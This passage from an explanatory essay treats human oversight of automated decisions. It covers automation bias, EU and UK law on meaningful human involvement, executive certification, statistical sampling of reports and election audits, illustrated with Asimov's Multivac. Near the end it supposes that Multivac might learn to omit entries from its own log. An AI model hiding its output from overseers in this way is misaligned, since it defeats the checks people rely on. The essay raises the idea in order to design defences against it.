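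*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result with professional pilots. The pilots flew scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead them to miss a problem or take a wrong action. Imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. In a later analysis of the same data, performance was related to whether pilots reported that they had internalised a sense of accountability. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because pilots who feel accountable may be more conscientious to begin with. It does suggest that telling people they are accountable is not enough to make them feel accountable.

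*Don't blame me* suggests one possible reason. In its drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A checker who has no time to open the files may feel a similarly weak link to the outcome, even if his contract makes him responsible for it. Feeling accountable also wouldn't give him the time to open them.

### Judging people by process or by outcome

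Gulliman judges Othman by whether a murder happens, which is *outcome accountability*. Under *process accountability*, he would judge how Othman reached his decisions: whether Othman looked for evidence against an entry, followed the rules on arrests and reported serious risks in time.

Outcomes are a poor guide to how well Othman worked on a given day. Suppose the two murders on the list are independent and each has a 15 percent probability. If he does nothing, there is a 72 percent chance that neither happens and he keeps his job. If careful work lowers each probability to 5 percent, there is still a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one happens and he is punished. The target of a whole year without murder is even harder to meet. If murders continued to average 6.5 a year, he would have about one chance in 670 of success. Even if he cut the average to one a year, he would fail 63 percent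 of the time.

Under process accountability, people can follow a procedure without doing any good. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, as the procedure required. Someone also has to know what a good procedure is, and Gulliman knows much less about that than Othman does. If Gulliman judged only the process, Othman could satisfy him with complete paperwork while the predictions got worse.

Gulliman could reduce both problems by judging each person on how well they followed the procedure, and judging the procedure on its outcomes over thousands of entries. Othman would then not lose his job over a single murder if he had done everything that could reasonably be expected of him. But if half the people detained under a procedure had been detained because of mixed-up files, the procedure would have to change even though everyone had followed it.

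In the Manners case, Othman succeeded if judged by the outcome but did badly if judged by the process. His officers caught the boy before he reached the lever, but Othman had an innocent man arrested, overlooked a filing rule he knew well, and told the chairman nothing until the plan had almost worked.

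## What does the law require of the person who signs?

Under European data protection law, a machine's decision still counts as automated if an employee merely signs it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them as seriously, as the refusal of a loan might. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person put their case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

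In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that, to count, human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them, the decisions are still automated.

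Suppose Gulliman signed all 75,000 entries in his report but had time to examine only 72. Under the regulators' test, any decisions based on the other 74,928 would count as automated despite his signature. Cigna's patients had to argue a similar point from the wording of their insurance plans. The GDPR's duty falls on the organisation, so Article 22 stops an employer from relying on signatures on unread decisions but does not punish the employee who signed them.

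The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, applies when police forces process data to prevent or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the directive forbids solely automated decisions that harm or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

### Scores that somebody else acts on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will pay their debts and supplies this score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

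The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The CJEU was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. Applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA could withhold it.

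By the same reasoning, the supplier of the system in the burglary town might be making decisions once the superintendent ordered his officers to visit everyone on its list. The judgment doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score's supplier counts as making the decision. A bank that departed from the score in one case out of ten could still argue that its staff made the decisions.

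The United Kingdom put the regulators' idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The Act uses the same wording for the police.

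The Act also allows private organisations to automate more decisions than the old rule did, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In many cases, meaningful human involvement now determines which safeguards the person affected receives, rather than whether the organisation may automate the decision. The safeguards include information about the decision and the chance to contest it.

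### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only a profile of a person or an assessment of their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. An agency may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Much of Gulliman's report would probably be illegal in the EU, because Multivac names people such as Joseph Manners before any such facts exist. The burglary town's system might be illegal too, depending on which records it uses.

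Other systems that assess the risk of offending are "high-risk", as are many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take.

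These measures must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the list covers epistemic access and causal power fairly well but includes little on self-control beyond automation bias.

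The word "enable" matters because a provider can supply a working override button that no overseer ever presses. Article 26 addresses part of this problem by requiring the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

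Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer. A deployer could train an overseer well and then assign her 10,000 cases a day. A regulator could reasonably object that "support" includes enough time, but would have to rely on its own reading of a general word.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, for example when software compares faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker catches 80 percent of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, one checker would let through 20 percent of the wrong matches, but two would let through only 4 percent. The second check also doubles the staff time, and if each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches, the pair will lose nearly 10 percent of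 them. A second checker helps less if both make the same mistakes, perhaps because they see the same misleading photograph. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, including policing, hiring and credit scoring. An amending law postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

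### The air passenger case

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU had to decide whether human review could justify a system that screens everybody and is usually wrong about the people it flags. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send the booking records of every passenger on flights into and out of the EU to a passenger information unit in each country concerned. The records include names, routes, contact and payment details, and baggage information. According to the European Commission, airlines send them 24 to 48 hours before the scheduled departure.

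Software compares each record with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe patterns that investigators associate with crime. The Commission's examples, which come from national authorities, include booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, choosing a longer and more expensive route than a tourist normally would, and packing luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. These criteria are meant to find people the police do not yet know, but an innocent traveller could meet any of them.

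The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in July 2017 to annul the law that put the directive into effect there. The Belgian law also covered trains, buses and ships. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU, which ruled on 21 June 2022.

The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review had found the match to be incorrect for at least five out of six people flagged. Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, gives the Commission's percentages. For every million passengers, they come to:

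| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| People passed on to the authorities | 400 | 1,100 |
| People not passed on | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flagged people not passed on | 84 percent | 81 percent |

The 2019 percentages give slightly less than five out of six. In both years, the figure is the share of hits that reviewers rejected, so its accuracy depends on their judgment. They may have cleared some real offenders, and many of the people they passed on for further examination may have been innocent. Austrian reviewers rejected more than 99.8 percent of their hits in early 2019. Austria may have used broader databases or had stricter reviewers, but it is impossible to tell which from the rejection rates alone.

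The Ligue argued that so many errors made the system unnecessary. At the hearing, the judge in charge of the case was particularly concerned about the false positives, according to Forget, who writes from the applicant's side. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* treats the error rate as ample evidence that the screening was unsuitable.

The CJEU nevertheless upheld the directive. It held that false alarms and misses could limit the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the software had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. This reasoning has some merit, because if one flagged passenger in six deserves a closer look, the software has greatly narrowed the search. The five false alarms may be tolerable if an officer spends a few minutes on each booking record, but not if the police stop all six people at the gate.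 The judges therefore made the system's suitability depend heavily on the human check.

### What the reviewer has to do

A person must examine every hit individually before the unit passes it on. The unit may do so only if the review finds something that can support a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. The offence must also have at least an indirect link with air travel. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that an officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough to show that link.

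Each country must give its reviewers clear and precise rules, and each unit must adopt objective criteria for judging hits, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which officer is on duty. The reviewer must also consider whether the hit resulted from discrimination. The unit must keep records of its reviews for later inspection. When the police decide what to do about a passenger, they must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.

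The CJEU combined this oversight of individual entries with rules for the system as a whole. The units must review their criteria regularly and use what they learn from false positives to reduce their number. The criteria must take account of circumstances that suggest innocence as well as guilt. They may not put people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or religion, even if the wording looks neutral. Data protection officers and national supervisory authorities monitor whether the processing is lawful, and the officers must have access to the criteria and databases.

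The judges also excluded machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such a system could make individual review pointless, since a reviewer might be unable to tell why it had flagged someone. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, concludes that human involvement does not solve the problem of opacity, and calls the ruling a de facto ban on machine learning that prevents people from obtaining an effective remedy. She also discusses a narrower reading by the legal scholar Christian Thönnes, under which authorities might look for a system just transparent enough to escape the ban. She shares his concern but thinks such a system would be hard to find.

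Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger brings a case, the court must be able to examine all the evidence and grounds for the decision, including the criteria. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

### What individual review can and cannot repair

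Individual review works best for mistakes that the reviewer can see. If a passenger shares a name with a wanted man but was born 20 years later, an officer with both records can clear her in a minute. Reviewing every hit is also manageable because the software flags less than 1 percent of passengers. In 2019, it flagged 5,900 per million, which would take one checker about 490 hours, or 82 working days, at five minutes a hit.

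The reviewer also never sees those passengers' records. If the software misses a trafficker, no hit appears, so nobody examines his record. Even a perfect reviewer could only remove false alarms.

A hit based on behaviour is harder to judge than one caused by a mistaken name. Someone who takes a long and expensive route may be visiting a friend on the way, but the booking record will not show this, and an officer who studied it for half an hour would learn little more. The requirement of reasonable suspicion protects the passenger, because an officer who cannot find better evidence has to discard the hit.

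In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the judges never dealt with the low base rate, which makes a high rate of false alarms almost inevitable. The judgment also set no limit on how many false alarms a system may produce. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials can engage meaningfully with thousands of false matches.

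They also warn of "selective adherence bias", the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it agrees with one's prejudices. A reviewer may question a hit on a businessman but accept an equally weak one on a member of a minority. This is harder to detect than simple automation bias because the reviewer's overall rejection rate can look reasonable.

Human review also cannot undo the screening. European law treats the transfer and analysis of the records as an interference with privacy, even if the passenger is never inconvenienced. A reviewer can prevent a needless arrest, but only after the unit has collected and analysed the data of everyone on the flight.

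Some countries were slow to put the judgment into practice. In March 2025, nearly three years after it, the EDPB was still urging national legislatures to amend their laws as soon as possible. Forget notes that Belgian reviewers must validate a hit within 24 hours.

### Vouching for more than one person can inspect

The head of a large company cannot check every invoice, just as Gulliman cannot check every entry. Even so, section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report.

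Each officer states that he has reviewed the report. He also states that, to his knowledge, it contains no important statement that is untrue or misleading, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. These statements do not mean that he has checked the individual transactions.

The rest of the certificate concerns the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent and detect mistakes. The officers accept responsibility for these controls. They certify that they have designed the controls so that important information from others in the company reaches the officers, that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work, and that the report gives their conclusions. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving people with a significant role in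 them.

If Gulliman had to sign a similar certificate, he could truthfully say that he knew of no threat to Multivac. He would have more trouble certifying that important information reached him, because Othman and Leemy had kept the Manners entry off his list. An honest evaluation might have included asking how an entry could disappear before the report reached him.

Under British law, every senior manager in finance has a written statement of the activities he is responsible for, rather than a certificate to sign for each report. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those activities, the regulator can penalise him, but it must prove that he failed to take the steps that someone in his position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A manager may delegate work to a suitable person, but must then oversee how that person does it.

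TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its main supplier. He was responsible for making sure the bank had good grounds to believe the supplier was ready, but the regulator did not expect him to inspect the supplier's code.

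The American food safety case *United States v. Park* (1975) shows that an official can have such a duty without signing anything. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and still found some when they returned several months later. Park said he had asked the responsible staff to deal with the problem and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250.

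The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It ruled that the government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He didn't need to have known about the rodents or taken part in storing the food. But the law did not require the impossible, so he could offer evidence that he had been powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have done so.

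The authorities had already written to Park about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, which weakened his case because it gave him reason to know that he could not simply rely on his staff. Three justices dissented because they thought the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict him without finding that he had been careless.

| Standard | What the person vouches or answers for | What he need not do |
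|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | The report is accurate to his knowledge, and he has evaluated the controls behind it | Check every transaction |
| UK senior managers | He took reasonable steps to prevent breaches in his area | Guarantee that there are no breaches |
| *United States v. Park* | He used his authority to prevent or promptly correct violations | Do what was beyond his power |

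### Examining cases and maintaining the checks

The reviewer of a flagged passenger has a duty to examine that case. If he approves it without reading it, he breaches that duty even if the passenger turns out to be a trafficker. A senior manager has a duty to maintain a working system of checks, and a single mistake does not show that he has failed. But he may fail in that duty before anything goes wrong, for example by never asking whether the checks work. British regulators can penalise a manager for breaking the separate conduct rules on effective control and delegation, whereas a case like Park's begins only after a violation.

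Gulliman could not examine 75,000 entries, and a law that required him to would only encourage him to sign them unread. He could fulfil a duty to maintain the checks, which would require him to find out how many entries the staff examined, make sure that serious cases reached him, and act when he learned that something was wrong. After one arrest caused by a mixed-up file, he could no longer assume that the existing checks were enough. If the government had refused him the money and authority for better ones, he would have something like the defence of powerlessness in *Park*, whatever his moral reasons for staying in the post.

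A duty to maintain the checks is not enough for Clara Reed, whom officers held because of another woman's debts, because Gulliman might have taken every reasonable step and would then owe her no remedy. In the air passenger case, the judges required both kinds of duty: reviewers must examine each hit, and authorities must monitor the criteria.

### Does certification change anything?

Signing for a system of checks can become as much of a formality as signing cases without reading them. Many companies ask lower managers to certify their own parts of the accounts before the chief executive certifies the whole, and those managers may ask their subordinates to do the same. This can reveal problems if somebody at each level checks the figures, but if nobody does, the chief executive is relying only on other people's signatures.

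The words "to his knowledge" can also protect an executive who doesn't ask. Richard Scrushy of the American hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several of his former finance chiefs had admitted to fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a later civil case, where the standard of proof was lower, a judge found that he had known about the fraud and taken part in it.

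Some evidence suggests that the Act changed how companies behaved. Companies can make profits look better by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending just before the end of the year. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) reports that the first practice became more common until 2002 and then declined, while the second increased after the Act. Executives seem to have become more careful about the accounts they signed, but some found another way to reach their targets. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also changed the rules for auditors and followed several famous scandals.

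Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation of the senior managers' rules in 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour. This is weaker evidence, since firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

Independent testing can find problems that managers miss in their own controls, even when the managers know that their chief executive will have to sign for those controls. Another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404, requires the auditors of larger companies to test the controls themselves. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors, not the companies, had detected most of the weaknesses that remained uncorrected, and that companies often underestimated how serious the weaknesses were.

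## What can a small sample show about the whole report?

An overseer who vouches for a system of checks needs to know how many mistakes get past it. If Gulliman's checkers thoroughly examine a few hundred of the 75,000 entries, picked at random, he can estimate how many of the rest contain a mistake and how far off that estimate might be. A mistake here means something a checker could find, such as a mixed-up file.

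In a simple random sample, every entry has the same chance of selection. Gulliman could number the entries and draw numbers from a drum. Taking the first 300 would not be random, because entries printed together may come from the same district. Choosing suspicious entries is not random either. It may turn up more mistakes, but it cannot show what share of the other entries is wrong.

### What a clean sample rules out

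Suppose that a share *p* of the entries contain a mistake. One random entry is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random entries are all sound with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If 10 percent of the entries were faulty, a random sample of ten would contain no faults about 35 percent of the time, so finding none would prove little. A random sample of 100 would contain no faults less than once in 30,000 tries, so an overseer who found none could safely conclude that fewer than 10 percent of the entries were faulty.

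Statisticians often say that a clean sample rules out an error rate at 95 percent confidence if that rate would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent, Gulliman needs 0.99^n to be below 0.05, where n is the number of entries he checks. The smallest n that works is 299, and all 299 entries must be clean. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 25 hours, or a day's work for about four people.

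A shortcut called the rule of three avoids the trial and error. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *np* is about 3 and the highest error rate compatible with a clean sample is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1 percent, and one of 3,000 rules out rates above about 0.1 percent. The 72 entries that Gulliman could check alone in a day would rule out only rates above about 4 percent.

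Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a subgroup, *n* is only the number of people in that subgroup, so the assurance is weaker. If 30 of Gulliman's 300 clean entries concern fraud, he can rule out only error rates above about 10 percent among fraud entries.

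The 95 percent figure describes how reliable the method is over many samples. If the true error rate were 1 percent, about one in 20 samples of 299 entries would still contain no errors. Gulliman would therefore mislead himself if he drew a new sample every morning and quoted only the one with the fewest errors. He can demand stronger evidence, because the calculation also works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.6, and he needs 459 entries with no errors to rule out a 1 percent error rate.

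The value of a clean sample also depends on how reliably the checkers notice mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If Gulliman's checkers notice four out of every five mistakes, their 299 clean entries rule out only error rates above 1.25 percent.

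Most samples will contain some mistakes. If checkers find six in 300 entries, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 percent, or 1,500 faulty entries in the whole report. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or about 550 to 3,200 faulty entries. To halve the width of this range, checkers would need to read roughly four times as many entries.

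### Why the length of the report hardly matters

The formula (1 − p)^n does not depend on the length of the report. In practice length matters slightly, because a checker does not examine the same entry twice, so each sound entry examined slightly raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. This noticeably improves the chance of finding a faulty entry only if the sample is a large part of the report.

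| Entries in the report | Clean entries needed to rule out a 1 percent error rate | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 271 | 18 percent |
| 7,500 | 293 | 4 percent |
| 75,000 | 298 | 0.4 percent |
| 7,500,000 | 299 | 0.004 percent |

A report a hundred times as long as Gulliman's would need a sample only one entry larger, so a rule that sets the sample as a percentage of the report usually requires too many entries or too few. For the 2026 elections, Wyoming's lawmakers required counties to hand count 5 percent of the ballots in certain races, as Wyoming Public Radio reported in *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Five percent of Gulliman's report is 3,750 entries, more than twelve times what he needs to rule out an error rate of 1 percent. In a 200-entry report, the same rule would require only ten entries, and even if all ten were correct,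 about a quarter of the report's entries could still be wrong.

Gulliman has to check more entries if he wants a separate answer for each district. To rule out a 1 percent error rate in each of 50 large districts, he would need about 299 error-free entries from each, or nearly 15,000 in total.

### Why a sample misses a single grave mistake

A sample of 300 entries from 75,000 has a 0.4 percent chance of containing any particular entry, so Gulliman's checkers would almost certainly not have seen Clara Reed's entry before officers detained her over another woman's debts.

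If 2 percent of all files were mixed up, the same sample would have a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one of them. Gulliman could then look for the cause and correct it everywhere, which might protect the next person in Reed's position. But if hers were the only mixed-up file in the report, his sample would probably miss it, and he would correctly conclude that such mistakes were rare and leave her file uncorrected.

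Enlarging the sample helps little, because the checkers would have to examine half the report to have an even chance of reaching any particular entry. They would do better to decide in advance which mistakes would do the most harm and check every entry where those mistakes could occur.

### Checking the gravest entries in full

In *stratified sampling*, the overseer divides the report into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose Gulliman puts the 200 entries that could lead to the most serious harm in one group. Checkers examine all 200 and find 10 mistakes. They also examine 300 of the other 74,800 entries, chosen at random, and find 3 mistakes.

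| Group | Entries | Checked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Others | 74,800 | 300 | 3 | 748 |
| Total | 75,000 | 500 | 13 | 758 |

The 3 mistakes in 300 entries suggest an error rate of 1 percent in the second group, or 748 mistakes in its 74,800 entries. Adding the 10 known mistakes gives an estimate of 758 for the whole report. Applying the pooled rate of 13 in 500 to the whole report would wrongly give 1,950, because the gravest entries make up 40 percent of the checked entries but less than 0.3 percent of the report.

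The estimate of 758 is very uncertain because nearly all of it depends on three mistakes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 165 to about 2,170. If the checkers examined 1,200 of the other entries and found 12 mistakes, the estimate would stay at 758, but the interval would narrow to about 400 to 1,310. Checking the additional 900 entries would take 75 hours.

Gulliman can be more confident about the gravest entries because the figure of 10 doesn't come from a sample, although the checkers may have missed some mistakes. The method also finds these 10 while there may still be time to prevent a wrongful arrest. A simple random sample of 500 from the whole report would include only one or two of the gravest entries on average.

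Much then depends on which entries count as grave. If Gulliman ranked them by probability alone, he could leave out an unlikely catastrophe. The action an entry could trigger and the harm of the predicted crime are together a better guide. Reed's entry could lead to a night in a cell, so a rule that counted every possible detention as grave would have covered it. If the report contained thousands of such entries, the Board would need more checkers or would have to let officers detain fewer people.

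### Finding what the report leaves out

A sample of the report, however large, cannot include an entry that the report leaves out. A *completeness check* tests whether the report omits anything that belongs in it. The entry naming Joseph Manners was missing from Gulliman's list, so Gulliman would not have found it even if he had read all six inches of the list.

This kind of failure also occurs when nobody is hiding anything. *Latah County completes full recount after 2,343 ballots were missing* (KIVI, 2026) reports that the totals published on the night of the 3 November 2026 election in Latah County, Idaho, left out 2,343 of the county's 18,104 ballots, or about 13 percent. The machines had counted these ballots, but the results had not fully reached the reporting system. Checking a sample of the published results against their ballots might have revealed no fault, because the published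 results could all have been accurate. Officials discovered the omission in a routine review after the election. A recount of all the paper ballots left every outcome unchanged, including that of a school levy that needed 60 percent of the vote and had passed with 60.34 percent.

An entry can be missing because the system never produced it or because somebody removed it afterwards, and each case needs its own check.

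To look for missing entries, the overseer has to sample people who are not on the list. The names should come from a source outside the system, such as a register of births, because the system's own files omit anyone who has no file. For each person, a checker looks at whether the system has a complete record and whether anything in it should have led to an entry. In Asimov's story, a sample of 50 people from Baltimore's birth register would probably have included several under eighteen. The checkers would have found that none of these children had their own file, which might have reminded Othman that an entry for a father could refer to his son.

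Such a sample is less useful for counting rare misses. In the burglary town, 20 of the 9,800 unlisted adults are future burglars. A random sample of 300 unlisted adults has about a 54 percent chance of including none. Even if the sample includes one, his record may contain no sign that he is one until he commits the burglary.

The overseer can check for removed entries by comparing the report with the machine's log of the entries it produced. If each entry has a serial number, a missing number shows that an entry has disappeared. A computer can compare every entry in moments. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes a similar comparison for elections, posting each county's list of stored ballots alongside a comparison of that list with the machine's records of the votes.

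The log must also be protected from later changes. For an audit in June 2026, Georgia's officials used a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered even slightly. They posted the hash of the machine's vote tallies on social media on the day the audit began, and later released the file. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that the tallies had not changed in between, as The Citizen explained in *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

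If Multivac had sent Gulliman its log and a hash each morning before Othman's staff could edit the list, a clerk would have found one logged entry that was not in the report. Gulliman could have asked about it while the probability was still 12.3 percent. He would have known about the emergency, though he might have handled it badly, as Othman expected.

An overseer cannot find an entry in the log if the machine never logged it. Multivac might learn to leave entries out, as Othman fears, and ordinary software could omit them because of a programming fault. The overseer therefore also needs records that the system does not produce. The Corrections officers who surrounded the Manners house must have received orders, and somebody presumably paid them. Gulliman's clerk could have compared the day's arrests with the day's entries and found that Joseph Manners was under arrest but not on the list.

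### Testing the people who check

All these estimates depend on how many mistakes the checkers notice. One way to measure this is to plant entries with known mistakes among the real ones. Similarly, airport security software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it.

If Gulliman plants 50 faulty entries and the checkers find 40, they seem to detect about 80 percent of mistakes. With only 50 entries, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 66 to 90 percent. At 80 percent, the earlier estimate of 758 mistakes in the report would rise to about 950, and the checkers would probably have missed two or three mistakes among the 200 most serious entries.

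Planted entries are especially useful when real mistakes are so rare that a supervisor might not notice for months that a checker had stopped looking. With one planted mistake each working day, a checker who approved everything unread would miss about 20 in a month. Planting correct entries that look suspicious shows how often checkers wrongly reject an entry.

The test is fair only if the planted entries resemble real ones. If all of them contain obvious misspellings, a checker could score 100 percent and still miss mixed-up files. Checkers must not be able to recognise the entries as planted, and someone must remove them before an officer acts on one. Planting a fictional person with a fictional address is safer than planting a false accusation against a real person.

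Two reviewers can also reveal how much they miss without any planted entries. Suppose both examine the same entries separately. The first finds 40 mistakes, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 50 different mistakes. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If she finds half of all mistakes, and she found 30, there must be about 60:

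40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

So there are probably about 10 that neither reviewer found. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that a mistake found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. The second assumption often fails because some mistakes are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 90 mistakes, of which 15 are so obvious that both reviewers find them. Of the 75 harder ones, the first reviewer finds a third (25), the second finds a fifth (15), and 5 are found by both. The totals are again 40, 30 and 20, so the calculation still gives 10 missed mistakes, but the reviewers have missed 40.

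The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same things. Othman and Leemy both forgot that a father's file includes his children, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that the Manners entry was sound. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers have different strengths, because they have fewer finds in common. Gulliman should treat the figure of 10 as a reason to look further, and choose reviewers with different training who cannot see each other's notes.

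### How election audits use small samples

Election officials in several American states check machine counts of millions of ballots by comparing them with a random sample of the paper ballots, in what is called a *risk-limiting audit*. If the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won, they stop. Otherwise they examine more ballots, and may end up counting all of them by hand.

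The Washington Secretary of State defines the *risk limit* as the maximum chance that the sample misses an error large enough to change the outcome. With a limit of 5 percent, an audit has at least a 95 percent chance of detecting and correcting a wrong outcome. Colorado began with a limit of 9 percent and reduced it to 3 percent as its counties gained experience, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*.

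The size of the sample depends mainly on how close the race was. If a machine reads a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, the margin changes by two votes. The machines would therefore have to misread at least 1 percent of the ballots this way to turn a tie into a reported lead of 2 percentage points. Ruling that out at 95 percent confidence takes 299 ballots that all match the machine's records, just as it took 299 clean entries to rule out a 1 percent error rate. A lead of 12 points would take about 49 ballots, and a lead of 0.2 points about 3,000. This simplified calculation applies to audits that compare single ballots with the machine's record of each. Officials use more cautious formulas, and need many more ballots if they can compare only batch totals.

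In 2022, Colorado's auditors examined 6,454 of the state's 3,526,411 ballot cards, or about 0.2 percent, under a risk limit of 3 percent. They compared 233,223 votes on these cards and found 186 discrepancies, fewer than one in a thousand, according to the Colorado Secretary of State. Georgia compares batches of ballots rather than individual cards. It audited all 5 million ballots after the 2020 presidential election, when the margin in the state was 0.2 points. In 2024 the margin was 2.2 points, and officials planned to check only 200 to 300 of 15,703 batches, as Niesse (2024) reported in *Dice roll in Georgia kicks off randomized ballot audit of presidential election*.

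Auditors make mistakes too. Most of the discrepancies in Colorado apparently came from people picking up the wrong ballot or entering a vote incorrectly. In one Wyoming county, auditors found 10 discrepancies and traced every one to their own hand count. A disagreement between a checker and the machine therefore needs another look before anyone decides which was wrong. Colorado's teams include members of both parties and compare the ballots "blindly", as CPR News (2022) put it, which makes the machine's answer less likely to sway them.

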